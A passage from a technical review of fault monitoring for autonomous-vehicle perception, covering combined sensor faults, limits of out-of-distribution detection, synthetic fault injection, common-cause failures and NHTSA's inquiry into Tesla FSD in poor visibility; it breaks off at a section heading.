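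The method can't run as a monitor in a moving car because it needs the correct output of each module, which isn't available during driving. Engineers can get this information from a simulator, which stores the position of every object, or from recorded logs after a real drive. In a field test with a real car, a person on site compared the perception system's output with the street and noticed that it was missing a pedestrian about 13 metres ahead, next to a parked car. Correcting the clustering module's output made the pedestrian appear.

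Diagnosing a pair of injected faults also took an average of 2.5 interventions and 3.9 minutes. That is acceptable after an incident, and engineers could use the diagnoses to label simulated fault combinations and train a faster monitor on them.

### Faults that need each other

Wang and colleagues assume that any one fault on a causal path is enough to cause the failure, so the failure remains until every such fault is corrected. They report finding no cases in their setting where several faults had to act together to cause a failure, either in the bugs reported for Autoware or in related publications, and they leave such cases to future research.

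The missing cyclist looks like one of these cases. The system loses her only because both branches fail, and Wang and colleagues treat those branches as alternative paths. Redundant modules exist so that one fault isn't enough to cause a failure, so the failures that still occur should often involve faults in more than one branch.

The lidar in fog shows how the assumption can mislead a search. Neither the fog nor the worn laser hides the obstacle alone, but together they reduce its return to 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent needed to detect it. Clearing the fog raises the return to 50 per cent, and replacing the laser raises it to 40, so either change makes the obstacle visible again. A program that stops after the first successful correction would report one fault and leave the other in place, where it could combine with later fog or another worn part to hide an obstacle again.

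The taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues contains several such pairs. A worn scanning mechanism in fog produces irregular blind spots that move. Heat can deform a radar's housing and redirect its beam, which worsens false targets from reflected signals. Poorly synchronised radar frames can combine with delayed echoes to produce duplicate targets. The crack in the cracked lens also helps to cause the second fault, because it lets in the moisture that condenses behind the lens.

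Replacing a module's output can't separate the crack from the condensation. Both are in the camera, so substituting the correct list of obstacles removes the effects of both at once. The program would correctly identify the camera's branch, but if a mechanic only dried the lens, the fault would return after the next damp night. To distinguish the two, the program would have to rerun the scene with an image that contained the crack but no moisture, which requires a realistic model of how light passes through both.

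The bug reports and the taxonomy don't really contradict each other. Developers report problems in software, and few of them test cars with cracked lenses. The taxonomy lists physically plausible pairs but doesn't show how often they occur or how strongly the faults in each pair interact.

### An experiment with withheld pairs

According to Possenti and colleagues, earlier studies of sensor faults give little attention to combinations. Tian and colleagues included simultaneous faults caused by the same environmental condition in their fault-tolerance tests. Dong and colleagues tested object detectors with noise in the lidar and camera at the same time. Such tests measure whether perception or driving gets worse, but a monitor also has to identify both faults.

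A direct test could start with 20 of the 94 routines in the fault injection toolkit, which form 190 pairs. After removing pairs that can't occur together, researchers would withhold half of the rest and train the same detectors on three sets of data:

- single faults only
- single faults and the pairs that are not in the test
- single faults and the pairs that are in the test

Each set should contain the same number of recordings from the same number of drives. Otherwise the comparison would have the same weakness as the bearing comparison, where removing combinations also removed variety. The test should use new drives and report, for each pair of faults, how often the detectors named both, one or neither, and how often they named a third fault that wasn't present.

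If detectors trained on single faults did almost as well on the withheld pairs as detectors trained on those pairs, a list of single faults would be enough. If both did badly, the second fault would probably be masked, and the monitor would need another sensor or more time, since more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. If only the detectors trained on single faults did badly, engineers would have to record combinations. Results from the middle training set would then show whether they need to record every pair or whether training on some pairs helps detectors recognise others.

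The same data would also allow researchers to measure the interactions. They can make four versions of each clean recording, with no fault, fault A, fault B and both, and calculate:

*i*_AB = *x*(both) − *x*(A) − *x*(B) + *x*(none)

If a feature is 0.2 in the clean recording, 0.5 with mud, 0.6 with glare and 0.7 with both, the interaction is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2, or −0.2. Researchers could then check whether the detectors fail mainly on pairs with large interactions.

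A program that simulates a pair of faults has to apply its routines in the right order. Fog lies between the scene and the lens, so the program has to add it before the condensation, and both before the electronic noise. Even in the right order, the image contains only the interactions that follow from the routines. For example, a program that draws a crack and then blurs the image doesn't calculate how moisture inside the crack bends the light.

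The most important pairs of faults therefore need real sensors, but not necessarily a moving car. Researchers could park a car in front of a fixed scene and record it with clean sensors, with mud on the camera, with the lidar turned by one degree, and with both faults together. For the cracked lens, they could record a test pattern through an intact spare lens and a damaged one, first in dry air and then in humid air.

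## Detecting fault types never seen in training

Researchers can stage only faults that someone has thought of, such as mud, a turned lidar or both in front of a parked car. Nobody had thought of burned pixels until a laser damaged the first camera, so a monitor built before then would have needed some general rule to catch them.

### Why some faults always get through

No general rule can catch every fault, for a simple reason:

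1. A detector divides all possible inputs into a set *A*, which it accepts as normal, and the rest, which it flags.
2. To be usable, it has to accept nearly all normal inputs, so *A* can't be empty.
3. Engineers fix *A* before the new fault occurs.
4. If the fault produces data with distribution *Q*, the detector misses a share *Q*(*A*) of the faulty inputs. If all the fault's data fall inside *A*, it misses every one.

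A detector that looks at single images will miss a frozen camera that repeats a good frame, because it has already accepted that frame. Comparing successive frames reveals the repetition, but a detector that does this can still miss a fault in which the camera software replays the last ten seconds of video, because it has already accepted nearly every pair of successive frames.

When normal and faulty data overlap, even a detector designed for the fault makes mistakes. Suppose the average brightness of normal frames is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, and an exposure fault spreads it evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. A quarter of the frames of each kind then lie between 0.5 and 0.6. A detector that flags everything above 0.5 has a false alarm rate of 25 per cent, and one that flags everything above 0.6 misses 25 per cent of the faulty frames. In general, for normal data with density *p* and faulty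 data with density *q*:

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ∫ min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) d*x*

For a fault that nobody has recorded, *q* is unknown, so engineers can't calculate this limit.

### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, ask when a learner that sees only normal data can approach the best detector available to it. They measure a detector's error as:

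*R* = (1 − *α*) *R*(normal) + *α* *R*(unfamiliar)

Here *α* is the share of unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if the expected gap between the learned detector's error and the lowest possible error shrinks to zero as the number of normal samples grows. The gap must shrink at the same guaranteed rate for every permitted combination of normal and unfamiliar data.

Overlap usually makes this impossible. In the brightness example, the best detector accepts everything up to 0.6 if 10 per cent of frames are faulty, but flags everything above 0.5 if 90 per cent are. In each case it misclassifies about 2.5 per cent of all frames. The normal recordings are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which threshold is better. Fang and colleagues prove that if all combinations of normal and unfamiliar data are possible, no learning algorithm succeeds unless all the detectors it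 can choose from divide the inputs in the same way.

They also prove a second impossibility result for data that don't overlap. It relies on three assumptions about the available detectors:

- For every input, at least one of the detectors would flag it.
- The detectors have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can divide into normal and unfamiliar in every possible way.
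- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, but fault types never seen in training are still difficult to detect because the gaps between recorded samples may contain either more normal data or a fault.

If inputs are bounded and only a finite number of normal distributions are possible, detection is learnable provided that, for each normal distribution, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error on the normal data and on every possible kind of unfamiliar data at once. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

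Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found these results too pessimistic compared with how well detectors do in practice. They considered a weaker requirement for learnability, under which the number of samples needed may differ from case to case. They showed that a lack of overlap is not enough to meet even this requirement, which disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper, but they found further assumptions that are enough.

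| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable if sample size may depend on the case | Learnable with one sample size for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than *τ* between normal and unfamiliar data | Yes | Yes, if the normal data are bounded |
| A smooth density for the normal or the unfamiliar data | Yes | Yes, if the normal data are bounded |
| Normal data fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
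| A convex region, and normal data with a density | Yes | No |

If every faulty input lies more than *τ* from every normal one, the detector can avoid missing any fault by accepting only inputs within *τ* of a recorded normal sample. This works even with a single sample. More samples only reduce false alarms, but reducing them substantially may take an enormous number. If normal data fill a range of 10*τ* in each of eight features, covering that range takes at least 25 million samples, even with ideal spacing.

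The assumption also excludes some of the most difficult faults, such as a camera turned by one degree, because no gap separates its images from normal ones.

### The limits of a perfect density model

With unlimited data, a density model could learn exactly how often normal driving produces each input. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even this would not be enough. A computer can store the same picture in different ways without losing information, and the choice shouldn't affect whether the picture counts as abnormal. But it does affect the density. If an invertible function *f* turns a number *x* into *z*, then:

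*p*(*z*) = *p*(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|

Suppose the brightness *x* of normal frames lies between 0 and 1 with density 2*x*, so dark frames are rare. The table shows the density of a dark frame and a bright frame when the computer stores *x*, *x*² or *x*⁴.

| Brightness | Stored as *x* | Stored as *x*² | Stored as *x*⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The dark frame has the lower density in the first version and by far the higher density in the last, although the frames and their frequencies are the same. Such changes are common in practice because most cameras store brightness on a curve rather than in proportion to the light.

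Le Lan and Dinh show that one can turn any continuous distribution into a uniform one in this way, provided its density is positive throughout a convex region. Every input then has the same density, so a density threshold can't separate normal inputs from anomalies. The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed to address this weakness of density models also fails, because every input has exactly the average score.

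The argument assumes that no way of representing the data is better than another. Engineers usually have reasons for their choice of features, and Le Lan and Dinh recommend making this prior knowledge explicit. Keser and colleagues' good results with Grounding DINO features depend on the features as well as on the density model, so they are compatible with the theorem.

Later papers disagree about why density models fail in practice. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) objects that earlier explanations, including the one by Le Lan and Dinh, assume that normal and unfamiliar data overlap. It explains the failures using intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways data can vary locally. Simple images vary in few ways, so the region around them can have a high density but contain almost no probability. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based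 OOD Detection* (2026) builds on an explanation based on entropy. The title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) suggests that the problem may also be less common outside images.

### False alarms and missed faults

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not missed faults, because *Q*(*A*) depends on data that nobody has.

Some recent monitors set their thresholds on normal data alone. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) trains an autoencoder to rebuild sequences of lidar features from normal operation. The monitor raises an alarm when the smoothed error exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors on the training sequences. This threshold implies a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, but the actual rate may be higher because a network usually rebuilds its training data better than new data.

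*REDACT* (Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar threshold with a cross-check within a single image. Its walking robot divides the features from its depth camera into 24 cells, and each cell predicts the same summary of the whole view. The robot ignores a cell whose prediction is too far from the median of the others. The thresholds come from about 3,500 simulated runs with clean images.

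If a fault corrupts no more than 11 cells, the median stays within the range of the healthy predictions, whatever the fault is. This protects the median as a reference, but a corrupted cell's prediction may still agree with it. Kirdwichai and colleagues warn that a fault may go undetected if it shifts many predictions together.

### Withholding whole types

Researchers can estimate how many new faults a monitor would miss by treating known faults as if they were new. They have to keep the whole fault type out of the training data, the choice of features and the setting of the threshold. If they hold out only some of the fog images, for example, the detector has already learned to detect fog from the others. Zhu and colleagues broke this rule in their bearing tests by using the held-out faults to set the threshold.

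Similar faults should be held out of training together. The injection toolkit has separate routines for a broken lens and a broken lens with condensation, but both draw cracks, so neither fault is entirely new to a detector trained on the other.

The number of withheld types matters more than the number of images. If a monitor detects all *m* withheld types, and future types were a random draw from the same population, then with 95 per cent confidence it would miss at most this share of future types:

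1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)

The limit is 26 per cent for 10 types and about 3 per cent for 94, the number of routines in the toolkit. However, the withheld types are not a random sample of future faults, because engineers can only withhold faults they have thought of.

*Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) closely follows this design in a search for defects in blocks of data from ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN. For each type of defect, the researchers used a model trained only on the other types. They compared it with a simple scan of the data, and also tried adding generic artificial defects that didn't imitate any particular type.

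| Detector | Unseen types of defect found, per cent |
|---|---|
| Simple scan | 24.5 |
| Trained on the other defect types | 17.9 |
| Trained on the other types, with the scan as a safety net | 22.8 |
| Trained half on the other types and half on generic defects | 33.8 |

Training on a list of known defects made the detector worse than the scan at finding new ones. With the safety net, it found nearly all the strong hot spots, noise bursts and dropouts, so most of the defects it missed were weaker or of other types. When its training included generic defects, the detector did better than the scan but still missed two-thirds of the unseen defects. These numbers don't apply to cameras, but a car's monitor could have the same problem if it were trained on a narrow list of faults.

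### Results for cameras and lidar

Tests on perception sensors are less strict, but they suggest that detection depends heavily on how severe the fault is. The best detector that Keser and colleagues tested had not been trained on fog, and it missed many images with thin artificial fog but none with dense fog.

However, a monitor's score may track severity better for some faults than for others. *DRIVE-C* (2026) measures how well a model's health score for camera images follows the severity of 12 kinds of damage. The correlation was 0.77 for underexposure and 0.73 for motion blur, but only 0.12 for defocus blur and −0.16 for sensor noise. For noise, the score stayed almost flat from the mildest level to the most severe. Engineers therefore can't assume that a monitor will eventually detect a fault as it gets worse.

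Small faults inside the perception network can also go unnoticed. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) tests an AI agent that diagnoses and repairs damaged image classifiers. When the agent was told that a fault existed, it repaired the classifier in 41 of 42 runs, although five of the seven fault types were missing from the library of repair scripts used for comparison. When it had to decide whether there was a fault, it left all six healthy models alone but missed four faults, each of which reduced accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

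*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) tests a driving system on camera and lidar damage more severe than in training, but greater severity doesn't make a known fault a new type. The paper states that this test doesn't establish general detection of unfamiliar data in the real world.

Unfamiliar objects are difficult to detect in real recordings, even though researchers have studied them more than unfamiliar sensor damage. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) applied four camera methods to the front view of a car and scored them on the area covered by lidar points. Their AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.91, but with thresholds set to find 95 per cent of the anomalous points, they also flagged between 62 and 78 per cent of the normal ones. The paper attributes some of these false alarms to differences in how datasets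 label things such as parking lots.

None of these tests withholds a radar fault.

### No direct comparison

There appears to be no published test of a fault classifier, an anomaly detector and a cross-check between sensors on the same withheld faults. The closest is a comparison of three monitors for an aircraft's landing camera by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*:

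- One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted range.
- Another compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training images.
- The third checks whether the outputs of the runway detector's last layer resemble those it produces when it is right.

The researchers added fog, noise, brightness changes and two kinds of blur to 2,212 images at three strengths, which gave 33,180 test images. The monitors had not been trained on any of these corruptions, and the 79 runways were also new. The position monitor can't detect any of the corruptions, because they change only the image.

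Dario and colleagues count an image as dangerous only if the runway detector gets it wrong. If the detector finds the runway despite fog, rejecting the image counts as a false alarm. They measure false alarms separately from the share of dangerous images that a monitor catches, so a monitor can't score well on both by rejecting everything.

The experiment includes no classifier trained on named faults and no second sensor that detects the runway. The aircraft's position could provide a cross-check, since it determines where the runway should appear in the image, but the position monitor doesn't use it this way.

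In a full comparison, cross-checks would do better at detecting turned sensors, and an anomaly detector would do better at detecting burned pixels that cross only the sky. A single average over all faults would therefore mostly reflect which faults the researchers withheld from training.

### Training on synthetic anomalies

Engineers can't record an unknown fault, but they can train a detector on artificial damage and hope that it learns what damage looks like in general. The strongest evidence that this works comes from the ATLAS experiment, where training on generic defects nearly doubled the share of unseen defects that the detector found. A detector trained on generic defects alone found 35.7 per cent of all defects, 11 percentage points more than the scan.

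Training on one fault can also help a robot cope with another. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), researchers trained the robot model π0.5 with a camera image replaced by a black frame in 20 per cent of the samples. The robot's success rate then rose from 2.7 to 53.0 per cent when the scene camera froze, and from 0 to 30 per cent when the wrist camera froze. These figures measure how well the robot works despite the fault, so they don't show that a monitor trained the same way would detect a frozen camera.

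Results from the walking robot are evidence against relying on this approach. Kirdwichai and colleagues trained other controllers on some kinds of image damage and tested them on kinds they hadn't seen. At the highest severity, these controllers succeeded in 37 per cent of runs on average, while REDACT, trained only on clean images, succeeded in 74 per cent. REDACT also uses a different image network, so the training data doesn't account for all of the difference. Adding artificial damage to REDACT's training improved it further, which suggests that such training helps but doesn't fully prepare a controller for unseen damage.

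Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a theoretical objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that many detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. A classifier may be uncertain about a familiar image, and an image with unusual features may still belong to the normal data. Neither training on outliers nor using larger models or more data corrects this mismatch. The objection applies to detectors that use the features or uncertainty of a classifier trained for another task, but not in the same way to a network trained from the start to recognise damage.

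Results from the four camera methods tested on STU don't clearly show whether auxiliary training data helps. Two of the methods used such data, which in this field usually means examples of unfamiliar objects. At 95 per cent recall, one of these two had the lowest false alarm rate of the four (62 per cent) and the other had the highest (78 per cent). The methods also differ in other ways, so the test can't isolate the effect of the extra data.

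The variety of the artificial damage probably matters more than its amount. A detector trained only on black frames could learn that darkness means a fault. One trained on damage of many shapes, positions and strengths has fewer such shortcuts to learn.

### Injected faults and real damage

Most of the tests above use faults injected by software. This makes it easy to withhold whole fault types from training, because nobody has to break a sensor, but the simulated faults have only the effects that the programmer included.

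*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) simulates degraded optics as uniform blur across the whole image. Real blur is often uneven. In a set of video frames used in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), moving regions are blurred while still ones remain almost sharp. A detector trained on uniform blur might miss a frame in which only a passing cyclist is blurred.

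The choice of fault model can also change how many safety violations occur in a driving test. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, the rain effect from an existing benchmark led to an average of 25.8 safety violations in Apollo. When the researchers modelled rain on the camera lens and the lidar, the average was 38.7. For fog and mist, the two approaches gave almost the same averages, 0.3 and 0.2. The comparison doesn't show which rain model is closer to real rain.

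Injected faults may contain traces that no real fault has. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues marks artificial lidar points by leaving their time and laser channel undefined. This helps with labelling, but a network that reads these fields could recognise every added point without learning anything about lidar faults. Researchers would have to fill in plausible values in both fields before training or testing a detector.

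Real recordings provide a partial check on tests that use artificial faults. In the fog tests by Keser and colleagues, the miss rate for real images was between the rates for thin and dense artificial fog. In the rain tests, the same detector did much worse on real images than on artificial ones. However, only the artificial images had drops on the lens, so the two sets showed different faults, although both were called rain.

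Possenti and colleagues recommend treating results from their toolkit as evidence of a monitor's sensitivity, not as safety figures. If a monitor misses injected burned pixels at every strength, engineers have reason to look for a weakness before the car goes on the road. If it catches 95 per cent of them, engineers still don't know what share of real burned pixels it would catch. To find out, they could expose a few spare cameras to a laser and test the monitor on the resulting images, using none of those images to set its threshold.

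## Faults with a shared cause

A laser that burns a row of pixels in one camera can also burn the camera beside it, and a car that relied on the second camera as a backup would lose both. Engineers install redundant sensors and models because several rarely fail together by chance. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle with probability 0.001, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. A cause that affects both sensors can make that probability much higher.

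### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often calculate the difference with the beta-factor model, which dates from work on nuclear power plants in the 1970s. It splits each component's failure probability *p* into two parts. A share *β* comes from causes that disable all the redundant components together, and the rest comes from causes that affect each component separately. For two components:

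P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

If *p* is 0.001 and a tenth of failures share a cause (*β* = 0.1), the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The joint probability is about 0.0001, a hundred times the figure for independent failures. If only one failure in a thousand has a shared cause (*β* = 0.001), the joint probability is still about twice the independent figure.

Adding more copies of the same sensor hardly helps. If three sensors failed independently, the probability of all three failing together would be 0.000000001, but with *β* at 0.1 the first term stays at 0.0001 however many copies there are. Adding a third sensor to a pair prevents less than 1 per cent of the pair's joint failures, whereas halving *β* prevents about half of them.

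The model is crude for perception systems because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. Fog, for example, usually just makes each sensor more likely to miss something.

### Fog and clocks

Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the camera and the lidar miss an obstacle in particular conditions, and *p*_A and *p*_B their averages over all driving. If chance affects the two sensors separately once the conditions are fixed, then:

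P(both miss) = *p*_A · *p*_B + cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance is positive when the conditions that are hard for one sensor are also hard for the other. Suppose a car spends 1 per cent of its time in fog, and each sensor misses 5 per cent of obstacles in fog and 0.05 per cent the rest of the time. Each sensor's average miss rate is still about 0.001. But the probability that both miss a pedestrian who steps out in the fog is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. Over all the car's driving, fog alone contributes 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.000025, to the probability that both sensors miss the same obstacle, which is 25 times the figure for independent failures.

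A clock error can affect every sensor in the same way. Apollo places obstacles in world coordinates, so its software needs the car's position at the moment of each measurement. If a shared clock stamps all sensor data 0.15 seconds late while the car is driving at 20 m/s, the software places a broken-down van 3 metres too far ahead. This exceeds the 2.5-metre threshold for a misposition, but the camera, lidar and radar positions all shift equally, so every comparison between them passes. If only the camera's timestamps were late, its comparisons with the other two would fail. To detect the shared error, a monitor needs an outside reference, such as satellite time or a road sign whose position is on the map.

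### Networks with the same gaps

Two neural networks that share no hardware can still fail for the same reason. For example, if neither was trained on overturned trucks, both may miss the same overturned truck.

Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is an overturned truck, and each network misses 60 per cent of these but only 0.04 per cent of everything else. Each network again misses about 0.1 per cent of all obstacles. Both networks miss the same obstacle in 0.036 per cent of cases, which is 360 times the rate expected if their misses were independent, and nearly all of these obstacles are overturned trucks.

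Suppose instead that the second network was trained on different data that included overturned trucks but no fallen trees, and that fallen trees are equally rare. Each network is as accurate as before, but the joint probability falls to about 0.00000064. This is lower even than for independent failures, because each network is good at detecting the objects the other tends to miss. A smaller improvement also helps. If the second network still missed 20 per cent of overturned trucks, the joint probability would be about 0.00012, a third of the original figure.

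### A deer in the simulator

Antonante and colleagues describe a simulated case in which two detectors missed the same animal. Apollo was driving along a straight road when a deer crossed in front of the car. At first the deer was outside the area the lidar covered. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, so the comparison between them failed. The factor graph correctly identified a camera misdetection and raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision.

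As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres, both the camera and the lidar failed to detect it. Their lists of obstacles matched, every test passed, and the alarm stopped although the deer was still in front of the car. The alarm resumed once the deer was back in the radar's view.

The first alarm would have left plenty of time to brake. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s before the collision and could brake at 6 m/s², so it needed 1.4 seconds and about 6 metres to stop. Antonante and colleagues ran the scene ten times in different light and weather, including fog and rain. The warning time averaged 7.54 seconds and the speed 6.16 m/s, and there were no false alarms. Identification accuracy averaged 93.75 per cent, equivalent to one wrong entry in 16. Ten runs are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a monitor that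 raised a false alarm in a quarter of all runs would still have about a 6 per cent chance of raising none in ten.

The paper doesn't explain why both networks missed the deer. Both may have been trained on few examples of deer, or the simulated deer may have looked too unlike a real one for either to recognize, but one scene isn't enough to rule out coincidence. Either way, the monitor needed the radar to detect the failure. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could take into account that an obstacle is unlikely to have disappeared just because it left a sensor's field of view. This would have kept the alarm on, but it only works if some sensor has already detected the obstacle, as the radar had here.

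### Benchmarks that corrupt several sensors

Many robustness tests damage only one kind of sensor at a time. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026), for example, corrupts all six camera images while keeping the lidar clean, and then does the reverse. Possenti and colleagues list two earlier exceptions, the FADE framework by Tian and colleagues and a benchmark of 27 synthetic corruptions by Dong and colleagues.

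*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) allows a direct comparison of single and joint corruption. The researchers added simulated fog, snow and motion blur to nuScenes recordings and tested detectors trained only on clean data. The table shows the mean average precision, in per cent and averaged over all object classes, of BEVFusion under heavy corruption. BEVFusion is a widely used detector that combines camera and lidar, and it scored 68.5 on clean data.

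| Corruption | Lidar only | Camera only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 63.3 | 65.9 | 58.9 |
| Snow | 64.8 | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| Motion blur | 57.6 | 64.2 | 50.8 |

Fog lowered the detector's performance by 5.2 points when it affected only the lidar and by 2.6 when it affected only the camera. Fog in both sensors lowered it by 9.6 points, more than the 7.8-point sum of the separate losses. For snow, the separate losses add up to 9.2 points and the joint loss was 12.1. For motion blur, the sum was 15.2 and the joint loss was 17.7. According to the paper, this happens because a detector can rely on the clean sensor when only one is corrupted. Tests that corrupt one sensor at a time therefore underestimate the effect of bad weather, even if engineers add up the results.

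The choice of detector can matter as much as the number of damaged sensors. FUTR3D, an older design, scored 67.4 on clean data but 32.5 with snow in both sensors. The paper's new network scored 58.4 in the same snow test. It beat BEVFusion by 5 points in joint fog, but by only 2 in joint snow and joint motion blur. *MambaFusion* (2026) similarly reports large gains over older detectors when the data is corrupted but the sensors still work, and modest gains when both sensors are physically degraded at once.

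*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six object detectors on 16 corruptions, including fog, snow and six pairs of camera and lidar failures. Losing some camera images or some lidar echoes had little effect by itself, but losing both substantially reduced performance. Losing lidar beams was serious even without a second fault. In fog, the detectors held up at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres, but their scores dropped sharply at 50 metres. With timing errors, scores dropped sharply when the share of frozen frames rose from 40 to 60 per cent.

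Good performance on clean data was a poor guide to robustness. Is-Fusion had the best clean score of the six but kept only 62 per cent of it on average under corruption, while CMT kept 67 per cent. Snow was the worst corruption for four programs that draw road maps from sensor data, cutting their mean average precision from 62–75 per cent to 19–24 per cent.

The six pairs in *MSC-Bench* are joint faults, but most don't have an obvious shared cause. A crashed camera and a lidar with missing beams might both result from a failing power supply, or they might be a coincidence. The benchmark measures how much each pair degrades perception but not how often the pair occurs, so it can't supply a value for *β*. Mean average precision also doesn't show how often both sensors missed the same obstacle.

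### Tolerating a fault and reporting it

These benchmarks score detectors on the obstacles they find, not on whether they identify sensor damage. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), for instance, adds a module that lets a detector keep working when camera or lidar data are missing or corrupted. Such a module may improve the car's driving, but it does not alert anyone that the camera needs cleaning.

The network that did best in joint fog has one branch for camera features, one for lidar features and one for both combined, and it weights the three results by how reliable they seem. The weights come from a softmax, so they always add up to 1. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 show only that the network relied most on the combined branch, which it might do when both sensors are healthy or when both are in fog. A monitor needs a separate health estimate for each sensor, so that both estimates can be low at once.

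Reporting a tolerated fault matters because the fault can otherwise persist until a second one occurs. Suppose the camera and the lidar each develop a lasting fault once in 1,000 hours of driving, independently of each other. If fusion hides the first fault until a service 100 hours later, both sensors will be faulty together about once in 5,000 hours. If a monitor reports the first fault and the car stops within a minute, both will be faulty together only about once in 30 million hours.

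When a shared cause makes both sensors fail at once, the car doesn't have that minute to stop while one sensor still works. If a tenth of the faults affect both sensors, these double faults occur once in 10,000 hours, and monitoring for the first fault doesn't make them rarer. The monitor can still raise an alarm, but the car then has to stop with both the camera and the lidar faulty.

### Crashes in glare and dust

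Official records describe crashes in which a car with only one kind of sensor failed to detect that its view had deteriorated. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-only driver assistance system, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

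NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. In several of the crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

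These concerns are not a final finding of a defect. NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage in March 2026 and asked Tesla for more information in July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also requests all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

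Low sun or a dust cloud can affect several forward-facing cameras at once, and a camera-only system has no other kind of sensor to check the cameras against. FSD did not use radar, so the case is not an example of camera and radar failing together. It also doesn't show how many of the crashes radar would have prevented.

### How far diversity helps

Combining different kinds of sensors helps when the same physical conditions affect them differently. Fog scatters the light that cameras and lidars depend on, while radar's much longer waves pass through it with little loss. Suppose fog and other shared causes make the camera and the lidar miss the same obstacle with probability 1 in 10,000. Adding a radar that independently misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 lowers the probability that every sensor misses it to 1 in 10 million, whereas a third sensor that fails for the same reasons as the first two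 would leave the probability at 1 in 10,000.

Few causes affect only one type of sensor. Slush can cover a camera, a lidar's window and a radar's housing. If it also blocked the radar in one of every 100 joint misses by the camera and lidar, the probability that all three miss the obstacle would be 11 times as high. Possenti and colleagues cite separate studies of calibration drift caused by temperature in lidars and in radars, so heat could disturb both even though they use different waves.

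Radar helps more with detecting faults than with identifying them. If only the radar detects a pedestrian in fog, a monitor that selects the explanation with the fewest faults will identify the radar as faulty instead of the two optical sensors. Accounting for fog in the monitor, for example by raising the prior probability that both optical sensors fail, would make the correct explanation more likely.

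The benchmarks partly support this argument. In the BEVFusion results, heavy fog and motion blur harmed the lidar more than the camera, while snow harmed the camera more, so the two sensors have different weaknesses. But neither benchmark includes radar, and the detectors still lost more performance under joint corruption than their losses under separate corruptions would suggest.

These results provide even less evidence about training data. The detectors in both benchmarks were trained on nuScenes, so the tests don't show whether different data would have made their errors less alike. Different designs did lead to different weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that DeepInteraction did worse than BEVFusion on eight of the 16 corruptions, while CMT did better on all of them. However, these are average scores, and two detectors with different averages may still miss the same pedestrian.

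Engineers could measure the effect by running two detectors on the same labelled recordings and counting joint misses. If each detector misses 1,000 of 100,000 obstacles, both would miss about 10 of the same obstacles if their errors were independent. A count of 200 would be 20 times as many and would mean the detectors share a fifth of their misses. Engineers could then retrain one detector on different data and count again. If joint misses fell to 50 and each detector still missed 1,000 obstacles, the new data would have removed three-quarters of the shared errors. If the retrained detector now missed 3,000 obstacles, its higher miss rate would offset some of the benefit.

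Showing that joint misses are as rare as one in a million is much harder. It would take about 3 million independent obstacles with no joint misses to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. A van that stays in view for 100 frames counts as only one obstacle.

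## A new fault that occurs together with a known one

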